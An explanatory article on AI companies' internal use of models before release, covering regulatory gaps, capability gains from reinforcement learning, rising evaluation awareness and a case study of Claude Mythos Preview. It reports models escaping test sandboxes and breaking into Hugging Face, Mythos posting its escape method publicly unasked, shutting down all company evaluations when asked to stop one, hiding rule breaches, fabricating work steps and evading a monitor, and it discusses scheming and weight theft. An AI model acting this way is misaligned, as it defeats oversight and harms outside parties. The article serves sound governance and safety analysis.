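# Capability gains inside AI companies before release rules apply

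## What internal deployment is, and where the rules begin

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use only within the company that developed it. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, normally do this before they offer a model to anyone else. This phase lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, and some models are never released. Meanwhile, staff use the new model to write software, run experiments and develop later models, and the company may continue training it. Many of the developers’ legal duties begin only when outsiders gain access. Researchers, legislators and the companies disagree about whether that is too late.

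### From training to release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. During training, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and it can test or use any of them.

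A hypothetical model finishes pretraining in April. The company post-trains it through May and June and tests successive checkpoints for useful and dangerous abilities. In late June, engineers across the company start using it in their daily work. Customers get access in September. A release trigger is a legal or policy condition under which duties begin when a company offers a model to outsiders. For this model, the trigger first applies in September, after nearly three months of daily use inside the company. The frontier AI laws of California and New York contain such a trigger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and both tie the developer's public transparency report to that event.

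Real models don't always follow this order neatly. Staff can work with an early checkpoint while training continues on a later one, and a company can use a model before adding any safeguards. The length of the internal phase also varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, according to company statements cited in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, was available to staff for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

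### Use and testing

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition and contrast it with development, when a tool exists but does no operational work yet. They consider a system deployed once it performs tasks and creates value for the company.

Internal deployment differs from testing in its purpose. A tester wants to learn what the model can do and may discard all its output, while a user wants the output. In AI research the two often coincide. An engineer who asks a new model to find the fault in a training script gets a repaired script and some evidence about the model. Kwon and Casper argue that such work is both operational use and continuing development, which is a problem for any law that exempts research or testing. A wide exemption lets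 a company describe months of daily reliance on a model as an experiment, but a narrow one creates unintended paperwork for ordinary experiments.

A model can also harm outsiders while it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the incident and reports that the public had no access to the versions involved. A rule that covered internal use but exempted testing might not have applied to this incident.

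### How internal copies differ from public ones

Staff often use a different version of a model from the one customers later receive. Before release, a company usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage restrictions. Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful to them. The company knows its internal users and controls the environment, so it may accept risks that it would not accept from anonymous customers.

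Permissions also differ. Customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface. An internal copy may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other models. Staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who rewrites it to make the model always act in that employee's interest.

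Outsiders can't easily tell how common these arrangements are. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative and found no public evidence about the permissions that companies grant. They suggest that the whole company, selected teams or a handful of leaders might have access, and that the model might do anything from helping occasionally to working independently. The term "internal deployment" covers all of these arrangements, from a helpful-only model that three researchers run on an isolated machine to a model that changes code throughout the company, though the risks in those two cases have little in common.

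Much of the concern is about AI-assisted AI research, in which models write code, run experiments and do other work that improves later models. If AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement if it needs no human contribution. An internal copy with access to code and training runs is well suited to this work, so a company can use one model to help develop the next before the public has seen either.

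### The argument and its premises

The claim that release-based rules come too late combines three factual premises:

1. A model's capability can rise after pretraining.
2. The company relies on the model before release.
3. Legal duties begin at release.

If all three hold, outsiders learn of the gain late, after the company has begun to act on it.

Published training runs can test the claim about capability if developers score several checkpoints of one model on the same tasks. The claim matters because, if pretraining fixed what a model could do, regulators could roughly estimate its abilities long before release from the computing power used to train it. Substantial gains in post-training would make that estimate, or a test of an early checkpoint, out of date.

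AI companies' reliance on models before release is harder to establish than the popular figures suggest. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, but released versions may have written much of it. A review of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers more relevant evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the review covered three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, and attributes the productivity gains that staff described to those models. The gains were the staff's own estimates, but it is much less doubtful that employees had the models and worked with them.

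The premise about legal duties is too strong. Maheshwari and colleagues observe that the California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for risks from internal use and to report on them. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. A narrower version of the premise withstands these objections, at least in California and New York, where public reporting begins at release and any reports required earlier go to regulators confidentially and in summary form.

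Some outsiders also learn about new models early, by agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes arrangements under which those three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, let a centre in the US Commerce Department examine models before public release. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. But its access depended on the companies' consent, and it had no permanent legal standing. It may also get access to a model only after the company's own staff have started working with it. The conclusion therefore applies most clearly to the public and to officials without such an agreement.

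### Two kinds of surprise

A gain in capability may surprise the model's developer, or it may surprise only outsiders because the developer expected the gain, measured it and kept the measurements private. Arguments about internal deployment often treat these cases as the same, although they require different evidence.

Stix and colleagues write that if a company doesn't systematically assess a model before using it internally, it may discover the model's abilities by working with it, which the software industry calls "dogfooding". Staff then find some of the dangerous abilities only after something has failed, when many people may already be using the model routinely. Earlier tests and better forecasts would help prevent this.

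Even if training were predictable and scores rose exactly as the company's engineers had forecast, the public would still be months behind. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that external observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

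Two comparisons give some sense of how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in a document Anthropic had already published. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post of November 2026, Brinton used a chart from the same review to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one, day by day from late February to late September. He found an average gap of about 5 points on the company's capability index. This suggests a lasting gap rather than a brief delay around one launch, but it is one reader's calculation from a chart, and points on an index do not translate directly into risk.

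A developer that could show its forecasts were accurate would resolve the concern that capability gains might surprise it. Outsiders would know no more than before unless the developer also published the forecasts or the results.

### How the idea developed

In January 2025, METR argued in a short post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before its release. Company safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR, had until then concentrated on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But a test shortly before release comes too late if thieves have already stolen an AI model's weights, employees have misused it, or the model has pursued goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside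 computers.

METR also noted that a company can end the risk from using a model by switching it off, but the stored weights can still be stolen. It therefore asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what future models would be able to do, and secure the weights before building more powerful systems. It also asked companies to disclose how they manage unreleased models, and called for stronger whistleblower protection. METR still considered pre-release testing probably necessary, though insufficient, and it conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. It argued largely from principle and cited no incidents. An actual incident, the Hugging Face break-in, came later. It happened during a capability test, so earlier testing has its own risks unless the test environment is secure.

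In April 2025 Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, published the primer by Stix and colleagues. Its main addition was an account of companies' incentives to keep models internal. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might earn a company more through internal use than through sales, and withholding it would deny competitors the use of it. On this reasoning, companies would wait longer to release models, and might never release some of them. The primer also described two dangers. One was that a model that covertly pursued its own goals, which Stix and colleagues call "scheming", could gain influence over the development of its successors. The other was that a small group of people could accumulate great power through rapid progress that nobody outside the company had noticed.

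The forecast about incentives has only partly come true. Companies still release models, but Business Today's *Stop training new models*, relaying a November 2026 Axios report, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies check models for scheming before internal use, set rules on who may use a model and for what, create dedicated oversight bodies, and prepare documentation for selected government agencies. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some gaps might therefore be closed through interpretation, without new legislation.

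In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They argue that these texts carry over assumptions from product regulation, above all that development ends before deployment begins and that the risk comes from outside use. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. They identify three gaps.

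A law may leave it unclear whether a system that stays in-house is covered, or may cover it but provide no way to enforce the rules. If a company trained a very large model solely to automate its own research, the Senate bill would arguably require it to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model the company kept in-house.

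A one-off assessment of an internal model can become outdated as the model changes. For example, a company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day through February and connect it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do considerably more, yet the company can classify each small change as immaterial and disclose nothing. Public products change in a more orderly way because customers need stable versions. The California and New York laws shorten the delay in disclosure by requiring a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but the summary need not include the underlying test results.

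Officials cannot request data from a company if they do not know that the law covers it. Under the Senate bill, a firm could run a highly capable internal model for years without complying, and officials might learn of it only through a whistleblower or an eventual release. New York reduces the problem by making large developers register, but the register does not list the models they use internally. Registration is a company-keyed obligation, which applies to a developer because of its size, spending or activities, whereas a model-keyed obligation applies to a particular model because of its training compute or capabilities.

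All three examples are hypothetical. Kwon and Casper read legal texts closely to show what they would permit, but do not document a company that escaped a duty in this way. They also overstate their case when they write that internal deployment generates no outside signals. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies, and the events at Hugging Face involved a third party. But such signals are irregular, and a regulator could hardly plan its work around them.

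Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without choosing among them. A law could attach duties to what a system does, such as consequential work on which the company depends or access to sensitive infrastructure. That matches the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of its operations. A law could instead apply once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. This would be easier to verify, but would sometimes cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Continuous logs and inspections would deal with models that keep changing, but would require more staff and expertise.

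Later work turns to what companies should report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Its framework is meant for both public documents and the private reports that the new laws require.

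## What reinforcement learning adds: published training runs

Some developers and academic groups have published a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. Most of these training runs use tasks that a program can grade, either by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the model's code against prepared tests. Because no person has to grade the work, a company can repeat the process millions of times.

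### One update, step by step

One widely used method is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm that needed a second model to estimate progress. It works as a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
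3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers and one is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

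In a toy model of this process, a single adjustable number, the log-odds of answering correctly, stands in for all the weights. The chance of a right answer starts at 25 per cent, and one update with a step size of 1 raises it to about 34 per cent. If two of the next four answers are right, the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, and a second update raises the chance to about 46 per cent. Real training takes far smaller steps over billions of weights, limits how far one batch can move the model, and penalises drift from a reference copy.

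If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary training the model therefore learns least from the hardest questions. Training strengthens only what the model has managed at least once. Because the program scores the result and not the reasoning, training can also instil habits that nobody chose.

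### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training run that started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote more than five million answers. Simple rules rewarded correct results and the required format equally.

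The test was AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. In the current version of the paper, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent before reinforcement learning to 77.9 per cent after. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the trained model's score to 86.7 per cent. The answers grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though the training did not directly reward either behaviour.

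Both scores come from one model with one pretraining run, so the difference is due to what happened afterwards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 3.75 per cent of the computing power used in pretraining. A stage of that size would add little to the total measured against a legal threshold for training compute, even if the law counted it.

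R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built the more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues published scores for the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers do.

| Checkpoint | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
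|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 66.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 70.7 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a broader set | 78.1 | 44.8 | 71.2 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 53.3 | 71.5 |

An evaluator who tested only Dev1 would have judged the final model's science ability roughly correctly but badly underestimated its code editing, where the final score was nearly eight times higher. The second round of fine-tuning added about as much to the code-editing score as the first round of reinforcement learning had, so a rule that required new tests only after reinforcement learning would have missed that gain.

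### Whether the ability was already there

Guo and colleagues write that pretrained checkpoints hold "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made existing abilities reliable without creating new ones.

Researchers test this by giving the base model more attempts. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of independent attempts will look incapable on a single try but has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries.

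*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many, then more. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the single-attempt score on the training questions from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of problems solvable within 256 attempts fell.

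Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems. On 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. Luck explains little of the result on that set, but the equivalent check on AIME covered only a handful of problems.

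Two papers from 2026 support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* compares the probabilities that base and trained models assign to each next word, given the same preceding text. These probabilities differ most at the start of the response and much less after that. With a suitable opening cue, the untrained Qwen3-14B was nearly as accurate as the trained version.

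Most of the replies rely on longer or differently designed runs. One such run, ProRL (2025), trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues credit it with solution strategies beyond the base model's reach, while *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) traces the evidence to a type of letter puzzle on which the base model had done poorly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports prolonged training of a model of that size, with gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. Those averages show that longer training improves results, but not whether the base model would have found the same answers with more attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* gives clearer evidence from synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. Training in stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family of these problems.

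Outside help also extends the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. They then added a short round of fine-tuning before each round of reinforcement learning, using a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability. After three rounds, the average share solved was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Yue and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning extended what a smaller model could solve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds that accurate and sufficiently frequent feedback can teach behaviour that the base model had almost no probability of producing.

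The dispute has lasted partly because the two possibilities are hard to tell apart in a real model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that an apparently new behaviour may have been absent from the base model, merely improbable, or already present in the pretraining data. The study pretrains a small model from scratch on a simple artificial task to distinguish these cases. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the question may have no single answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do.

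On this evidence, short runs on ordinary mathematics problems mostly make a model more reliable at solving problems it could already sometimes solve, while longer runs, better feedback or a teacher model can help it solve new ones. Commercial developers can combine all of these, as DeepSeek partly did with R1, so the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to one technique used alone.

The distinction matters less for risk assessment than the heated debate suggests, because greater dependability is itself a large practical change. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right 60 per cent of the time will finish the job without error in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will do so in about 60 per cent. Extra attempts can make up for low reliability only when someone can recognise the successful one. That is easy for an attacker, who can see whether an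 exploit opens the system, but much harder for an engineer who wants a sound research plan.

The finding suggests that evaluators could improve early tests by giving an early checkpoint hundreds of attempts at each task and counting any success. This would detect many abilities that later training would make reliable. It would take more compute, and it would still miss abilities added by a teacher model or a longer training run.

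### How well developers can forecast the gain

Performance in the R1-Zero run jumped at around step 8,200, late in training. The developers had just doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words), and they attribute the jump to that change. Accounts of reinforcement learning often call its gains surprising, and someone who saw only the scores might have taken this one for the sudden emergence of a new ability.

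Khatri and colleagues tested whether developers can predict such gains in advance. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's score *R* as a function of the computing power *C* spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. With a starting score of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1, the curve gives 40 per cent after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 6,000 and 56 per cent after 18,000, so each tripling of compute past the midpoint adds less than the one before.

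In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast. A shorter run on a larger model gave a similar result. From repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

The forecasts hold for a fixed recipe, meaning a particular combination of algorithm, settings and data. Recipes had different ceilings, and some that led at low compute fell behind later. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A company that finds such an improvement can exceed its own earlier forecast and will know why, while outsiders will see that the model is better without knowing the cause.

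The test conditions also made prediction easier. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, and left the unstable early part of training out of the fit. They had promising results with a mixture of mathematics and code, but left agentic training, in which a model acts over many steps, to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds forecasts highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but more variable in coding and planning. This variability matters because coding and planning are central to the work companies want from internal models.

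Other work connects the final result to pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, called its loss, strongly predicted its score after reinforcement learning, but was a weaker predictor of its score just before. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the scores that post-training can attain from pretraining compute alone. These scores were much more predictable than those of the pretrained models, and the estimates had a calibration error of 2.2 per cent when tested outside the fitted data.

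This partly restores the idea that regulators could estimate a model's abilities from its pretraining compute. They would have to estimate what the model could do after good post-training, and leave a margin for unpublished methods. They could estimate performance on known benchmarks this way, but would learn little about a specific dangerous skill that has no series of past scores.

When the training recipe is stable and the task is of a familiar kind, capability gains are therefore more likely to surprise outsiders than the developer. The developer is more likely to be surprised by changes in behaviour that it was neither rewarding nor tracking.

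### Learning to recognise a test

The clearest published example of such a change comes from a closed model. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during a period of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had aimed at capabilities. They measured it in the model's written reasoning.

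The run was part of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and came before any safety training, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. Safety training therefore can't explain the rise. A reader in the same discussion asks why the finished o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints in the post's own experiment, and tentatively suggests that safety training came in between. If so, staff who use an earlier checkpoint may be working with a model that reasons about rewards more than the one customers receive.

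Tests of a model's conduct are reliable only if it behaves in the test as it would in real use. Results from an early checkpoint that seldom recognises tests may be fairly accurate, but the company won't be using that checkpoint by the summer. Results from the later model are harder to interpret, because it may be behaving well in response to the test. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI discuss reasoning about tests and rewards, which they call metagaming. The version on OpenAI's site gives the example of a model that correctly spots a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience to every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of the capabilities training, some of the reasoning was so elaborate that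 the researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in a test.

Open models show a similar rise on a smaller scale. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined four successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate stages. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and another AI model checked the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. In the 32-billion-weight version, these signs appeared in 0.9 per cent of answers from the base model, 3.4 per cent after fine-tuning and 6.1 per cent at the end of training. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. In the 7-billion-weight version, the rate reached 3.7 per cent after fine-tuning and was 3.2 per cent at the end of training.

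*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* attributes more of the rise to reinforcement learning. In that study, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers sharply reduced stated awareness, and reinforcement learning then raised it again on every benchmark. Heidari and colleagues' 7-billion-weight results show a similar but small dip and recovery. Fine-tuning can evidently raise stated awareness too, and the mix of training data affects the result.

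Counting what models write may also miss awareness they don't express. Heidari and colleagues found that, in all six models they studied, a simple statistical test on internal activity at the best layer could separate test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. They could detect the difference in Olmo 3 even before post-training. But the internal signal poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. Post-training may therefore have made the models more likely to express a distinction they had already learned in pretraining.

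It is less certain that awareness changes what models do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often. However, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* compares answers to the same prompts with and without remarks about being tested, across eight open models and four benchmarks, and finds negligible to small differences. The rise to 20.6 per cent is therefore a reason to doubt later test results, but it is far from proof that the model was faking them.

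### From open runs to closed models

The published runs show that a model can improve greatly between pretraining and release, but not how much of the improvement comes after a company's staff have started to use the model, because neither DeepSeek's scores nor the academic curves record when staff had access. If engineers get access only after training ends, one thorough test before they start could capture all the gains. If they start with an earlier checkpoint, the same gains arrive while they are using the model.

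Scale is another difficulty, because most of the experiments on new and latent ability used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. The extra compute might produce abilities that short academic runs never reach, or it might bring little further improvement. Which happens depends on training recipes and tasks that the companies keep private.

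The published tasks also differ from the work that causes the most concern. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Results on school mathematics can't show when in training Anthropic's Mythos Preview acquired its hacking ability, or whether its developers expected it. To settle such questions for a closed model, its developer would have to publish scores for several dated checkpoints on the same tasks, both allowing one attempt and allowing many, along with any forecasts it had made and the date staff first got access.

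## Claude Mythos Preview: weeks of internal use before the announcement

Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report of test results of the kind developers usually publish at release. The company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, which confirms Maheshwari and colleagues' figure of at least six weeks.

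| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 24 February | 24-hour safety review | A small testing group |
| 24 February | Start of wider internal use | Anthropic staff |
| Before 7 April | Work with successive versions | Staff, some pilot users and outside testers |
| 7 April | Announcement and system card | Staff and selected partners |
| 9 June | Launch of Mythos 5 and its public relative, Fable 5 | The public, for Fable 5 |

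On 7 April, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require this restriction. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which arrived 15 weeks after staff first had Mythos Preview. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests, although the public Fable models run with safeguards.

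Anthropic says its staff used the model extensively in their daily work during those six weeks, often with more permissions and less human supervision than earlier models had. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thinks the overall pace of research less than doubled, partly because new ideas still need computing power to test. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be overstated when someone checked them.

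### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company added a 24-hour review before wider use. During the review, the model had no access to the internal tools that would let it act on company systems, and reviewers ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also repeated an automated audit of its behaviour while suppressing its internal recognition of tests. This was a sensible precaution because, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying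 so.

The reviewers found no evidence that the model was coherently pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead. But they noticed that it was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps in its work.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had started using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company. In rare cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic concludes that the model was taking reckless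 shortcuts to complete users' tasks, and that later training greatly reduced the problem.

Anthropic writes of its decision to start using these versions, "We were not aware of the level of risk." Loosely similar cheating had appeared in training, but the automated audits could not imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. The 24-hour limit also led reviewers to concentrate on blatant failures. A longer review would help with that, but it would not solve another problem Anthropic identifies: a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of ordinary work, and a larger group would expose the company to the risk the review is meant to assess. Opening access in stages, with close monitoring at each stage, would probably handle this problem better than a single decision to allow or refuse access.

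### What the hacking tests found

Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic ran 35 hacking challenges from a public set, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. CyberGym is a harder benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on it, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

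The gap was wider in a test on an old version of the Firefox browser with some protections removed. Mythos Preview reliably exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern in internal testing was that the model could both build components of an attack from individual flaws and join them into a complete attack.

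Outsiders also tested the model before the announcement. METR, some government bodies and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had access. Anthropic says that one early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but does not name the testers. The same version failed on a simulated industrial system and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated isolated environment.

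The most detailed independent results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, centres on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, ending in full control of the network, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

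The simulated network was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network, but draws no conclusion about well-defended ones. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance over earlier models. They don't confirm the company's reports of new flaws in widely used software, because the simulation was not designed to test those reports.

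### Two versions of one model

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second simulation before, and in April Mythos Preview had become stuck in the simulation's ordinary office network.

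Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good at the 32-step attack, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18 per cent of the time, by chance. The second simulation makes luck a less likely explanation. So does a wider comparison in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which finds that an early checkpoint was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking benchmarks, while the later one was much stronger.

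Epoch AI also identifies the later checkpoint as the version that Project Glasswing partners received on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results were for a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. Readers could not have known this until May, although AISI had tested its copy competently and reported the results accurately.

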